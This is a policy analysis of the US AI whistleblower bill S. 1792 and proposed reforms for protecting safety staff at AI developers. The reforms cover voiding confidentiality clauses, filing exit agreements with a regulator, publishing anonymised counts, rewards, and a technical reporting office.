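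*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence bill was still under negotiation on 1 December. The AI dispute that drew the most attention was over exports of advanced chips to China. It is unconfirmed whether negotiators had kept the whistleblower amendment. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

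This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. If the president signs a defence bill containing the whistleblower terms before that date, they will become law. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce S. 1792 under a new number, and it will have to go through committee again.

The bill's prospects may improve. Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the Senate, and Bernie Sanders will probably chair the committee responsible for the bill, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He has said that Congress is far behind in protecting the public from AI. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Three Republicans sponsored the bill in 2025.

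### What the bill would change about settlements

Under S. 1792, no "contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" could waive or alter a worker's rights. An employer couldn't use a hiring contract to force her claim into arbitration, or an exit agreement to take away her right to report.

Read literally, this provision would also void the release in every severance agreement, so a company could pay a dismissed engineer to drop her claim and still have to defend against it. Courts would probably not read it that way, because companies would stop paying for releases. The airline procedures also let the parties settle a pending complaint if the Labor Department agrees, so OSHA would probably review these settlements as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley. Congress could prevent years of argument by adding a sentence that specifies which releases are valid.

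The bill might also produce the first official figures on AI retaliation claims, because OSHA publishes outcomes separately for each whistleblower law. These figures would combine claims by safety researchers and hospital workers, and would leave out anyone who settled before filing a complaint.

### Voiding silence terms

Ganz and Koch recommend that whistleblower rights override any confidentiality agreement and that companies not be allowed to make contracts that prevent protected reports. S. 1792 includes the first recommendation. But a void clause can still frighten someone who doesn't know it is void, as Google DeepMind's British staff found.

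Gitau and colleagues would therefore ban employers from even imposing such a clause, as the SEC's rule does for securities reports. This is the easiest settlement reform to justify. A regulator could enforce the ban by reading a company's template agreement, and the worker would lose little, since a company shouldn't be paying for a promise it can't enforce. Congress should also require companies to tell people who have already signed, in writing, that they may talk to the government.

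None of this would let a worker tell the public what happened to her. A company could still pay for that silence.

### Filing copies with a regulator

Neither AIWI document proposes that companies file their settlements with a regulator, but OSHA's review shows how such filing could work. However, that review begins only when a worker files a complaint. Congress could instead require a large developer to send a regulator a copy of every agreement in which a departing employee gives up legal claims.

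The rule should cover all departing safety staff, whatever their reason for leaving. If it applied only to people who had raised a safety concern, companies would say that hardly anyone had. A developer with 300 safety staff, 15% of whom left each year, would file at most about 45 agreements. Most would use the same template, so one official could check them in a few days.

The main risk is that a worker who had settled a painful dispute might find the terms in a newspaper after someone requested the file. Congress could exempt the copies from freedom-of-information requests and let companies black out names and sums, though the regulator would then need another way to ask for the sums. The rule would also cover only written agreements, so a company could still let a dismissed employee keep her equity on the unspoken understanding that she would stay quiet.

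### Publishing anonymised counts

Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies regularly publish how many whistleblower complaints they receive, how the complaints end, how long they take, and ideally how much whistleblowers recover. The agency could add totals from the agreements that companies filed.

Suppose six developers filed 400 exit agreements in a year, 30 of them with people who had reported a safety concern. Suppose also that 12 of those 30 people (40%) received more than standard severance, compared with 20 of the other 370 (about 5%). The difference wouldn't prove retaliation, because people who report problems may be more senior or better at negotiating. But it would be a good reason to look more closely, and nobody can make that comparison now.

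To avoid identifying anyone, the agency would have to combine the companies' figures, and perhaps wait until it had two or three years of data. The combined figure would not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. That drawback seems acceptable, because the figure would still show whether AI developers settle two of these disputes a year or two hundred.

### Investigating after the worker settles

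A regulator could also keep the power to investigate after a worker settles, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission often can. Neither AIWI document proposes this directly. The fine that Gitau and colleagues propose might allow this, because the Labor Department could impose the fine in addition to any relief for the worker.

This reform would probably reduce some settlements. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a complaint would lead to a $5 million fine. It might pay the engineer an extra $500,000 to drop the complaint. If the agency could investigate anyway, the company would have no reason to pay the extra $500,000, and the engineer would lose it. Her future colleagues would gain, since their employer could no longer avoid a fine by settling.

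The agency might also spend years on a case and prove nothing, as the nuclear regulator did with the Tennessee Valley Authority. Interviewing her colleagues would avoid that problem and wouldn't require her to relive the dispute.

### Privacy and quick payment

Many workers want a private settlement. A dismissed engineer may need the money now, and she may not want her next employer to learn that she was a whistleblower. If a company offers her $300,000 with confidentiality or $240,000 without it, she could reasonably choose the extra $60,000. A ban on confidential settlements would cost her that money, while the benefit would go mostly to other people.

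California's rule on harassment settlements lets a worker discuss the facts but also ask for terms that hide her identity. A similar rule for safety claims would be a compromise between disclosure and privacy. However, companies would press some workers to ask for secrecy, and an agency would have trouble telling which requests were sincere.

Filing settlement agreements confidentially with the regulator and publishing only totals seems better for most people. The worker would keep her privacy and could be paid without waiting for the regulator to read the agreement. OSHA's present system is slower because it must approve the settlement first. But journalists and researchers would learn much less than from a trial, and someone deciding whether to join a company wouldn't learn how it had treated the last employee who complained.

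### Cash rewards

S. 1792 offers no financial reward for reporting. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of almost $5 million each. Rewards of that size could persuade someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares to report.

But the SEC awards whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A warning about a danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty, so there would be no award. Rewards would encourage people to report fraud, which already has the best legal protection, and offer nothing to the engineer with the bioweapon result. Even if a developer paid SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for ignoring its own framework, the award under the SEC's formula would be at most $300,000.

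Congress could pay fixed rewards for warnings that an expert panel judged useful. The panel would often have to estimate the cost of a disaster that never happened, and some employees might delay a warning until it looked valuable. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting whistleblowers' shares vest early, which would compensate people for what they risk and wouldn't depend on a fine. But people who gave the same warning would receive very different sums depending on when they had joined the company.

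For safety staff, full compensation for lost equity probably matters more than a reward. If the law reliably made up their losses, fewer people would need to be as brave as Kokotajlo to speak out.

### An office for AI reports

Under S. 1792 a worker could report to "the appropriate regulatory official", but no federal official is responsible for dangerous AI models. She could write to Congress or the Justice Department instead, but whoever read the letter might not understand it. Every respondent in AIWI's survey doubted that government would understand and act on a concern.

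A dedicated office could help if it had technical staff. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency taking AI reports have ready access to technical expertise and offer confidential and anonymous reporting. They also want deadlines for responding to reports, and they regard the expectation that nothing will happen as the main deterrent to whistleblowers. The EU's directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

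The well-known whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study tended to turn to outside bodies over time, so an office should expect that many people who write in have already told their managers and can no longer hide that they raised the issue. About half of these whistleblowers suffered career harm, so the office should also check later whether the people who wrote in still have their jobs.

The office that receives reports would also need power to act, which Ganz and Koch call as important as the protections themselves. If it could only read reports, it would soon lose the trust of the people who sent them. Foreign spies would try to get in because it would hold a list of the worst weaknesses in the most advanced models, so it should be small and keep the technical details offline where it can.

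| Failure | Reform | In S. 1792? |
|---|---|---|
| The law doesn't protect reports of legal dangers | Protect reports of substantial and specific danger | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Outside testers have no protection | Cover anyone with access under a written agreement | No, only paid contractors |
| Forced arbitration hides disputes | Bar it | Yes |
| Void clauses still frighten people | Penalise the clause and notify people who signed | No, it only voids the waiver |
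| Lost equity makes reporting too costly | Count equity as lost pay | Unclear |
| Dismissal can cost a worker her visa | Let her stay while her claim is pending | No |
| Early settlements leave no record | File copies of exit agreements | No |
| Nobody knows how claims end | Publish anonymised counts | Indirectly, through OSHA's figures |
| A settlement can end any inquiry | Let an agency investigate afterwards | No |
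| Insiders have little to gain from reporting | Pay rewards | No |
| Officials may not understand a warning | Create an office with technical staff | No |

Several of these reforms depend on the last one, because someone has to receive the exit agreements, calculate the totals and interview staff after a settlement. The Labor Department has little reason to hire people who can judge a bioweapon test. California could start without Congress, because its Attorney General's office already receives reports under SB 53 and said it was hiring an AI expert. The state legislature could require large developers to send their exit agreements to the same office.
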